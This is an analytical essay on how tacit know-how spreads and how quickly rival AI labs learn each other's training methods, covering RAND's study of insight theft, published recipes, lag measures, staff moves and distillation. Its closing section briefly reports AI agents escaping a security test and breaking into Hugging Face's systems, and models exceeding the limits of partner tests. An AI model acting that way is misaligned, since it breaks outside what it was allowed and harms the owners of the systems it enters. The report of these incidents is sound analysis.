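A company that copies exactly copies many details that don't matter, including its equivalents of the precisely machined electrodes. The evidence for exact copying is also weaker than the evidence for the movement of people. Intel's case rests mainly on its own engineers' account, and Winter and Szulanski's article is largely an argument with illustrations. The method is nearly useless to a rival without the owner's help, because it requires free access to the original while it is running.

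### How know-how becomes ordinary

Tacit know-how tends to become easier to acquire as a field matures. Collins describes four ways this happens. Social contact brings out things that nobody had thought to mention. Better science explains why a step matters, so that people can write it down. The skill can also spread through a community while it is still tacit, because more people have been trained. And somebody may build the skill into a machine or kit, so that users no longer need to have it themselves.

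Gene splicing went through all of this fairly quickly. In 1973 only a handful of people could do it. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory taught the methods in summer courses, and in 1982 it published a manual based on them, *Molecular Cloning*, which became standard in laboratories worldwide. In 1986 the company Qiagen began selling a kit that purified plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry the spliced genes, in hours instead of days. By then thousands of students had learned the techniques in their ordinary training.

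*Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996) estimates that the stars' knowledge had extraordinary scientific and financial value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973. The end of that period, between 1983 and 1988, matches the arrival of the manual and the kits, although more competition among biotechnology companies might also have lowered the stars' value. *Commercializing Knowledge*, a later work from the same project by Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, makes the qualified claim that top scientists define a company's technology "at least following scientific breakthroughs".

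Preparing plasmids involved some craft even after it had become routine. In a 1992 study that Collins cites, Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch found that laboratories still varied in how they did it. But by then a beginner could get a usable result.

Know-how becomes ordinary when many people practise it and somebody can make money or a reputation by teaching or packaging it. Time alone is not enough. The sapphire measurements were about as hard to repeat in 1998 as when the Russians first reported them, because almost nobody else had learned to make them and there was no kit to buy. In a field that keeps producing new methods, some are always at the stage gene splicing had reached in 1975, however good the manuals for the older ones are.

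### When text is enough

All this suggests that text alone often fails a newcomer but can be enough for a reader who already has most of the skill. The first claim has better support than the second, because successful readers are hard to study. A company that learns what it needs from a document has no reason to tell the author. Some of the companies in Agrawal's sample that never spoke to the inventor may have been successful readers, but the result is an average and does not show which of them already knew enough.

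In the laser study, the British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. Yet apparently neither had thought of the simpler version, based on an electrode made of a row of pins. One sentence describing the pins would probably have helped researchers this capable more than a long manual would help a beginner.

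Newcomers can also manage without the skill when the product contains it. A company can use a laboratory reagent, for example, without knowing how to make it. Most of the university inventions that were ready for use when licensed were software or reagents, according to Jensen and Thursby, and universities licensed many of these for a fixed fee, with no royalty to keep the inventor involved.

Experts can also read the published work and still fail. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had most of the relevant skill, and the Russians' book had been available in English since 1985, but they still had trouble reproducing the high reading. An Australian group briefly reported an independent success in July 1999, using tungsten wire instead of silk, so an expert group could succeed without the Russians at its side. But the person who repeated the high reading at Stanford, on American-grown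 sapphire, was a member of the Glasgow team who had been in Glasgow when the Russian came to work there.

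## How much of the craft of training frontier AI models is tacit?

The physicists who struggled with sapphire already had most of the skill they needed, and so do the engineers at rival AI labs, who read the same papers and sometimes change employers. How much such readers can learn from a document depends on what kind of know-how the writer's lab has and how much of it can be written down.

Labs build a large language model in four stages. They first collect, filter and mix data, mostly text. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in that text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant, so in post-training people or programs score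 its answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In deployment, the lab makes the model cheaper and faster to run and connects it to tools such as a search engine. Each stage involves training craft, the know-how for turning computing power and data into a strong model.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, is probably the most systematic attempt to work out how this know-how could leak. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but not raw datasets, model weights or anything already public. The study groups insights by whether labs use them before and during pretraining, in post-training,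 or to run the finished model.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months as researchers found better methods. At that rate, a lab whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power to keep up.

The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person, ten worked through the materials separately, and the team also interviewed eight experts. The study lists 44 methods of stealing insights and rates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from hobbyists to the best-funded intelligence agencies. Most of the methods also apply to stealing weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, approaching former employees and drawing information out of staff in conversation.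 The experts worried most about people, particularly employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

Of the panel's twenty members, one is listed under AI research, one under AI safety, and the rest under some branch of security. So the panel knew a lot about how secrets get out, but was less able to judge whether a thief could use them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six traits.

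| Trait | What it covers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | How much information the insight contains | One person can memorise a small insight |
| Access | How many staff need it for their work | More people means more ways out |
| Medium | Whether it is in code, documents, slides or people's heads | Decides which methods of theft could work |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from how the model behaves | A rival may not need to steal it |
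| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and hardware | Makes it more useful to a rival |
| Shelf life | How soon it will be out of date, or others will find it | Limits how long it is worth protecting |

Several of these resemble Winter's scales, but tacitness has no separate row. Tacit knowledge in experts' minds appears only as one possible medium, alongside code and slides. The same training recipe may exist in several media, so a thief could copy the code, take the documentation or get a developer to talk.

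The most important finding here is that an insight's strategic value does not seem to correlate strongly with how easy it is to protect. For example, attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design behind today's language models, reshaped the field, yet workshop participants thought an overheard phone call could have given it away. If this holds generally, a lab can't count on its best ideas being hard to pass on.

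However, the finding rests on examples and on what participants said, not on a calculated correlation. The examples are all published techniques, so they leave out whatever labs could not fit into a paper and make valuable know-how look easier to express than it is. Attention also seems simple now partly because students have been learning it for years and free software implements it. An engineer who overheard the idea before it was published would have had to work out the rest alone.

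Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. This ability to use outside knowledge is absorptive capacity again, and rival frontier labs have plenty of it.

They also recommend dividing a lab into compartments. In their fictional example, Dr Chen works on data and wants to know about another team's training recipe. Under the stricter regimes, someone on that team writes her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data, leaving out the techniques. This works only if the summary can describe how a method behaves without giving away the method. That is often possible, but nobody tested how much a skilled reader could infer from such a summary.

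### Four kinds of craft

The table sorts the craft into four kinds by what someone would have to learn, which makes RAND's traits easier to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rate these kinds, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Kind | Example | Size | Where it is | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact ideas | How much text to use for a model of a given size | A few sentences | Code, slides, many people's memories | Sometimes |
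| Large engineering systems | Software that trains one model on thousands of chips | Tens of thousands of lines | Code, and engineers who know its faults | Barely |
| Data recipes | Filters, mixing proportions, instructions for people who score answers | Medium | Code, documents, suppliers, the data itself | Partly, in the model's answers |
| Judgement about experiments | Which of fifty ideas deserves a large test | Unclear | Mostly a few researchers' heads | Hardly at all |

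Compact ideas are the least tacit, though they can be expensive to find. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. The approximate version takes two lines:

computing = 6 × parameters × tokens

best number of tokens = 20 × parameters

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to find that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of computing. By this rule, GPT-3's computing would have been better used on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. A rival could learn the rule just by being told the ratio. The rule has also aged, since labs now often train on far more text per parameter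 to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Most of the know-how in engineering systems is already codified in software. Their size makes these systems harder to steal than an idea, but their specificity may protect them more. A training system is built for one lab's chips, network and storage, so a rival with different hardware would have to rebuild much of it. The tacit part is what the engineers know, such as which warnings are harmless and which mean stopping the run.

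The rules in a data recipe are easy to write down, but the reasons for them often aren't. A lab can state that it removes pages below some quality score, but it probably chose the threshold by trying several and looking at the results. Because the lab's data, filters and model size depend on one another, copying only some of them is risky, and a rival can't be sure that the threshold suits its own data.

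Judgement about which experiments to run looks like the most tacit part of the craft. Suppose a lab has fifty ideas, can test only ten at large scale, and only five would work. Picking at random would find one of the five on average, while a very good research lead might find three. She could probably explain some of her choices, but her explanations would not let a newcomer choose as well next quarter. If she tells a rival which three ideas worked, the rival gets this quarter's results without needing her judgement. Her tacit skill therefore protects the lab's future discoveries much better than the ones it has already made.

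Training a frontier model requires almost none of what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body, such as a feel for how much grease a thread needs. Every action ends as a command that the computer can record, so the craft should be easier to write down than laser building was.

### Two practitioners

Two people who have led the training of frontier models describe the craft differently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing industrial espionage in March 2025 when he said that among labs' algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The sum is plausible, since a small change that cut a lab's $1 billion training bill by a tenth would save it $100 million.

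John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was then responsible for its post-training, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that better post-training was "something of a moat" against competitors. He said post-training is a complex operation that takes many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge", so a competitor could not start one up immediately.

Amodei and Schulman each had some reason to lean the way they did. Amodei was asking the American government to help protect companies like his, and the case for help is stronger if a secret can be written in a few lines than if it takes forty people to use. Schulman was describing his own team's work, and people tend to rate their own work as harder than outsiders do.

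But the claims are compatible, because Amodei was talking about single secrets and Schulman about a whole operation. A company that wants to build a post-training team from nothing needs nearly everything Schulman mentions, but a rival that already has such a team may need only the few lines. For the same reason, the lens firm's double cure was worth little to a beginner but a lot to a competitor.

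Schulman also qualified his claim, saying that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, "catches you up to a large extent". He thought smaller companies were probably doing it, although the terms of service forbade it.

Schulman also said that the models labs train to predict which of two answers people will prefer learn subtleties that would be hard to put in an instruction manual. This is close to Collins's example of the master baker, since the standard for a good answer belongs to the people who use it. But Schulman guessed that a fairly short document could capture most of what such a model had learned.

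His account is more than two years old, and much of post-training now uses problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. These need less of a feel for what people like, so his remark about tacit knowledge may describe a smaller part of the work than it did in 2024. But running the operation still takes many people who know how their work fits together.

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that when he was arguing for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep improving with more computing and data, it felt like "a secret almost no one ever had". A couple of years later, he said, everyone had it. The idea is short and he was arguing for it openly, so others lacked the belief that it was worth acting on. The Glasgow physicists gained that kind of belief from their week in Moscow. A result that everyone can see, such as an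 impressive product, can also supply it.

### What published recipes leave out

Labs have published enough to test these claims a little. Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, is a useful case because Meta released the team's logbook along with the paper and code. The team trained a model about the size of GPT-3 on 992 chips for roughly two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Training also became unstable several times, and the error rate shot up. The team could usually recover by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. It learned to choose copies saved while a particular number in the software still looked healthy.

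The paper includes a chart of the learning rate over the whole run. A rival could copy it exactly, but that would be a mistake because the drops mark moments when Meta's run was in trouble. The useful know-how is when to intervene, which a reader can learn much better from the logbook's notes than from the chart. The logbook can't replace the experience of watching a run go wrong, but it records much of what the operators knew.

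The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, has gone further with its OLMo models, publishing the data, code, training logs and many intermediate copies of the model, so anyone with enough chips can rerun the recipe. The OLMo 2 report, from 2024, found that changing how the network rescales its internal signals made instability rarer. It also traced some of the spikes in error to text with long repeated sequences, although the same text did not cause a spike every time. Part of what Meta's operators did by watching and reacting is now built into the design of the network.

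Reproducing a partly published result is a harder test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. It published the weights and a report on the method, but not the training data or code. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had listed what they still did not know: how DeepSeek had put together its training problems, which settings worked best for models of different sizes, and how computing power and data traded off.

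DeepSeek's method was already public, under the name GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt gets a weight:

weight = (score − average score on that problem) / standard deviation of the scores

DeepSeek reported that a similar method raised the score of an existing open model with 32 billion parameters to 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition. Qiying Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the same model and got only 30 per cent with the basic method. *DAPO*, published about two months after R1, lists the changes that closed the gap and the score after each one was added.

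| Change | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long answers count fully | 42% |
| Replace problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed | 50% |

The last change shows how a detail can matter without being obvious. If all the attempts at a problem are right, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With sixteen attempts, a model that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will get all sixteen right in about 19 per cent of cases, and a model that solves it 99 per cent of the time will do so in about 85 per cent. As the model improves, more of the computing is wasted unless somebody notices and replaces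 those problems, a fix that can be explained in one sentence.

DeepSeek's report therefore supplied the general method, the news that it worked and a score to aim for. Yu and colleagues had to supply the small fixes and the training problems, which they rewrote so that every answer was a whole number that a program could mark reliably. As far as the paper shows, they did this without visiting DeepSeek. Text worked much better here than it did for anyone trying to build a TEA laser. This fits Amodei's description, since each fix is a few lines of code and together they raised the score by 20 points.

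The example has its limits. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used the same fixes, so Yu and colleagues may have reached the same result by a different method. The gains also depend on the order in which they added the changes, and a team presenting a new method has little reason to tune the baseline well. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 20 points is six questions. Teams that failed to reproduce R1 mostly didn't publish, and they may have lacked something this team had. ByteDance is also a major AI developer whose engineers already did this kind of work, so its success is evidence only about what expert readers can do.

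A published recipe also omits failures. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Only part of that paid for research behind V3. Still, a reader of the recipe can skip many of the experiments that didn't work, but misses most of what DeepSeek learned from them. A list of failures would be easy to write and would help a competitor rule out the same ideas.

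On this evidence, most of what a good published recipe leaves out could have been written down, and a strong team can often rediscover it by experiment. This know-how is therefore less protected than the word "tacit" suggests. The evidence is little guide to judgement about experiments, because a recipe gives only the results of that judgement.

### AI that writes down what experts do

At the leading labs, AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. This ought to reduce the share of know-how that is tacit, since an agent works from written instructions and can leave a record of every command and result. A researcher who used to adjust a setting by habit now has to tell the agent to do it, and that instruction is saved.

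The records also create new ways for information to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show staff material from compartments they have no right to see. At the two strictest of their five security levels, a lab would not use AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

Agents also have a kind of know-how of their own, which Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) call "tacit machine knowledge" in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*. A trained system, like a cyclist, has skills it can't explain as rules, and its makers can't explain them either. But the system is software, so a company can copy it to a second computer in the time it takes to move a file, whereas an apprentice takes years to absorb tacit skills. This know-how is therefore both tacit and easy to transfer, a combination that researchers on alliances had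 no reason to consider. The preference models that Schulman described are an example.

Their main case is NotCo, a Chilean food company whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based recipes. An early recipe for milk contained dill and came out green. Giuseppe had extensive data on ingredients, but nobody had written down that milk shouldn't be green. Chefs then tasted and corrected its proposals, and their judgements went back into the system. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that people can pass on part of their tacit knowledge through choices and corrections without stating it. The paper bases its argument on one company and draws largely on press reports and patents. Chatterji is also OpenAI's chief economist, though he writes that OpenAI did not support the work. The mechanism is still plausible, and post-training works in roughly the same way.

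AI may also be able to put experts' unstated rules into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues produced a rival guide by giving 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asking it to extract the experts' way of thinking.

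They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them different guides and asked each to reply to five pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained in five groups. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average gap in score between the experts' replies and the novices'.

| Guide | Expert's lead over the novice |
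|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Drawn from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | −0.09 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' own guide did (p < 0.01). Novices who used GPT-4o's guide scored about as well as the experts, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equal.

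The improvement was mostly in tone. The two guides differed by 0.818 points on caring, but the difference on usefulness was small and not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The interview guide listed encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies. So GPT-4o may have found something the experts did without mentioning it, or it may have written a more practical guide. In a related test, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college website did about as well overall as GPT-4o's guide, although the guide led to more useful replies.

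There are two further reasons for caution. First, the same model wrote the guide and marked the work. Cho and colleagues checked the marking against eight experienced tutors, whose rankings agreed with it fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Using another company's model as the marker gave similar results. Second, when they repeated the test in which a model writes the replies, this time with an older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, its guides did not help, though this may matter less each year as models improve.

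Training a frontier model is very different from tutoring. A tutor's reply is a few sentences, and everything relevant is on the page. Whether an experiment was a good choice may not be clear for months, and the answer depends partly on how the lab was using its chips that week. But a lab has thousands of logged experiments and a strong incentive to have a model search them for what its best researchers do. If that works, the lab will have a document that states part of its most tacit know-how in a form anyone competent could use, and that document could leak like any other.

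A lab's logs may not contain the data such a search needs. Cho and colleagues had a good reply and a weaker one to the same mistake, so the model could compare them. Logs show the experiments researchers ran but not the ones they rejected, and good judgement is largely knowing what to reject. That could also change, because when an agent drafts ten proposals and a researcher picks one, the nine rejected proposals stay on file.

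## How fast do rival AI labs learn each other's methods by other routes?

A written account of a lab's know-how helps a rival only if the rival would not soon have learned the same things anyway. If the rival would have worked out a technique in four months, a lab that reveals it in a report today loses four months of exclusive use. The lab loses almost nothing if a new recruit explained the technique to the rival last week. To judge what a safety exchange gives away, we therefore need to know how quickly rivals would learn the same know-how without it.

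How much a lab gains from a rival's disclosure depends on how far behind it already is. If better methods still halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a lab whose methods are all four months out of date needs roughly 1.4 times as much as the leader. A document describing all of the leader's methods would save it only that extra computing power.

### Measuring the lag

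Researchers can't directly measure how fast methods spread, because labs don't publish lists of what they know. Researchers can measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the scores of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test favours open models, because Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When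 Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

Later measures vary with the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cybersecurity tasks, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later update from Epoch. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index.

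| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Model from June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

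The last figure depends on the date of measurement. It is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time since then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

None of this evidence covers the labs most likely to exchange safety information, which mostly keep their best models closed. The published scores behind Epoch AI's estimate suggest that these labs are much closer together. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. The three models scored 155.9, 155.3 and 156.6, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Meta reached 155.1 in April. Labs that release equally good models on the same day cannot have copied them from each other's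 releases, because training takes months. They must have started with similar know-how or made up for the differences in some other way.

### Why a short lag is weak evidence

A follower's score depends on its computing power as well as its methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

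Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader's effective computing power (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold each year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the chips would be a year behind. If the follower is only four months behind, the leader has about 2.2 times its effective computing power, so something has made up a factor of about 4.6. The follower could have better methods of its own or be training on the leader's outputs, but we can't tell which from the lag alone.

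The lag also depends on access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months, as the United States restricts chip rentals and labs defend themselves better against distillation. This is a trade-press estimate, but the mechanism is sound, and most of it doesn't depend on what Chinese engineers know.

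Labs can also arrive at the same method separately. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws (including the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter) before DeepMind published them. They don't explain how. The people at those labs may have run similar experiments or heard about DeepMind's, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

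Release dates also hide private head starts. Buck and Anders say OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so a rival that matched GPT-4 four months after the release would really have been roughly eleven months behind. They think competition now makes labs release models much sooner, which should make release dates a more reliable measure of recent lags than of older ones.

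### What inside access is worth

Buck and Anders tried to estimate the value of private information directly. Buck compared a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know n months from now with a job at a frontier AI company, including the private information an employee normally gets. He asked what n would make the two equally helpful to him in making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months.

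The guess rests on three kinds of information, which he ranks by how much an insider gains.

- Safety work comes first. Insiders know much more about how labs train models to behave well, which problems come up, how labs prevent misuse, and how far to trust the people in charge.
- Model capabilities come second. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, but such long delays have become less common.
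- Algorithms and architecture come last. Buck doubts that labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind, and he thinks that most such secrets matter little for safety.

The figure is a guess. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median, but he says he isn't very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey. The figure also applies to one unusually well-connected person, who already hears a lot from friends at the labs. Someone without those friends would gain more from working at one.

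More importantly, the 2.5-month estimate measures what helps a safety researcher, and a rival lab wants other things. Buck ranks algorithms last partly because he can understand the risk of misaligned AI without knowing the settings of a training run. An engineer trying to match the model needs those settings, but she probably already has much of the relevant know-how. So the estimate could be too high or too low for a rival, and we should not read it as the time a secret takes to reach a rival lab.

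The ranking is more useful here than the number, because the information Buck finds hardest to get from outside, how labs make their models safe, is roughly what a safety exchange would contain. Rival labs may learn this kind of information by other routes more slowly than the short lags in test scores suggest. Buck and Anders also expect the lead to grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading lab could then keep its best models to itself for longer.

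### Talk and published work

Buck often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers outside his safety circle occasionally tell him things that sound like important secrets. So some know-how spreads through informal talk, but probably not all of it. OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason at length through trial and error, and Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about it. He and Anders believe that relatively little information was ever common knowledge inside the frontier companies without being public. If gossip worked very well, we would expect many such shared secrets, unless most of them became public almost at once.

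Gossip is better at conveying that something works than how to do it, but knowing that it works can be enough to get a rival started. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information.

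Both cases involve expert teams that were probably working on similar problems already. They are also successes, which people write about more than failures. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works, despite what they learn from others. Some of those experiments are presumably trying something new, though, so the amount of computing isn't a clean measure of how much work remains after copying.

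A rival that learns a method still needs time to build it into a model. Epoch gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving. The delay is the same whether the rival learned the method from a safety report or by another route, so it reduces the gain from both without changing how they compare.

### Staff moves and lawsuits

Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies in the heads of researchers who change jobs. She does not say how many secrets move this way, but her account fits the evidence from lasers and biotechnology, where know-how spread mainly through the movement of people.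 Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. They move to the labs with the most computing power as well as from them, so those labs gain too.

Employers have tried to limit such losses in court. California, where most of the American labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people working for a competitor, so a company usually has to show that somebody took or used a trade secret, which can be hard. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over engineers who had left to join it. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of them, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). The judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that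 OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

Know-how may still have moved. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge later refused OpenAI's request for $1 million in legal fees because xAI's claims, though they fell short, were not "objectively specious". xAI also would have had no case if an engineer had simply remembered what worked and chosen better experiments in the new job.

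Apple has done better so far. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of extracting secrets about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees. At a hearing in October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple. OpenAI denies the allegations, but agreed not to use the disputed information during the case and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination (The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). OpenAI in turn alleges that a former employee who went back to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. The dispute is about consumer hardware, so it is weak evidence about model training, but it does show that these cases draw on files and devices, which leave traces a court can examine. An engineer's memory leaves no such traces, so the lawsuits are a poor guide to how much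 tacit know-how moves with staff.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without contact with the people who made it. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and three American labs now share some information about such attempts.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only reason they keep up, or even the main one. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. She thinks several other factors matter at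 least as much, including the skill of Chinese researchers, cyber intrusions and insiders who pass on secrets, though she says public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

Epoch AI reaches a similar view from scattered benchmark results, and guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The student model also has to be large enough. On a hard mathematics test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

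Causal ambiguity gives little protection against distillation. A competitor of the lens firm has to guess which steps matter, but a lab can distil a model without studying how it was made, because its training software adjusts the student until its answers resemble the teacher's. Neither lab needs to know why those answers are good. The teacher is the product of hundreds of interdependent choices, which an imitator in Rivkin's model would fail to reproduce, but the rival only has to copy their result.

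The teacher model's owner can still control access by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or keeping its strongest model private. These measures protect the owner whether or not anybody understands how the model works.

A rival that distills a model gains ability without learning how the model's makers chose their data, which ideas they rejected or what they would try next. It still has to build its own system for training by trial and error, which Epoch thinks distillation can't fully replace. Buck and Anders add that distillation makes open-weight developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

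A rival that has been able to query a model for months may learn little from a safety document's description of what the model can do, but it could learn a lot from two sentences on how the developers corrected a fault in its training. How much those sentences give away depends on how soon the rival would have learned the same thing from conversations, staff who change jobs, or papers. The examples range from a rule that rivals knew before it was published to a method that OpenAI kept to itself for most of a year.

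Toner similarly says that test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue and the reasoning behind their safety measures overlap very little with trade secrets, whereas architectures, training recipes and full datasets are commercially sensitive. She does not discuss how labs carry out their safety training, which is partly a training recipe and is what Buck most wants to know.

She also points out that sensitive information is already at risk inside the companies that hold it. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about Google's AI chips. These cases are a good reason not to exaggerate the added danger of a disclosure if the concern is a foreign intelligence service. They are a weaker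 reason if the concern is a law-abiding rival lab, which would read a safety report but would not break into a competitor's network.

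## What do AI labs share for safety, and what could a rival learn from it?

How much a law-abiding rival gains from safety information depends a lot on the kind of information. Labs warn one another about attackers, disclose cases of their own models misbehaving, test each other's models and publish methods for training models to behave well. They have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their offices. A list of suspicious accounts contains almost no know-how about training models, but an assessor who spends four months among a lab's engineers could pick up a good deal.

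### Incident reports

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Labs have disclosed several other incidents since. Incident reports usually cover what the model did, why nothing stopped it and what the lab has changed.

In August, for example, OpenAI (2026) published an account of cases in which its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by outside partners. It attributed these cases to the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. Another lab can use the account to check its own tests for the same weakness, but learns nothing from it about how OpenAI trains a model.

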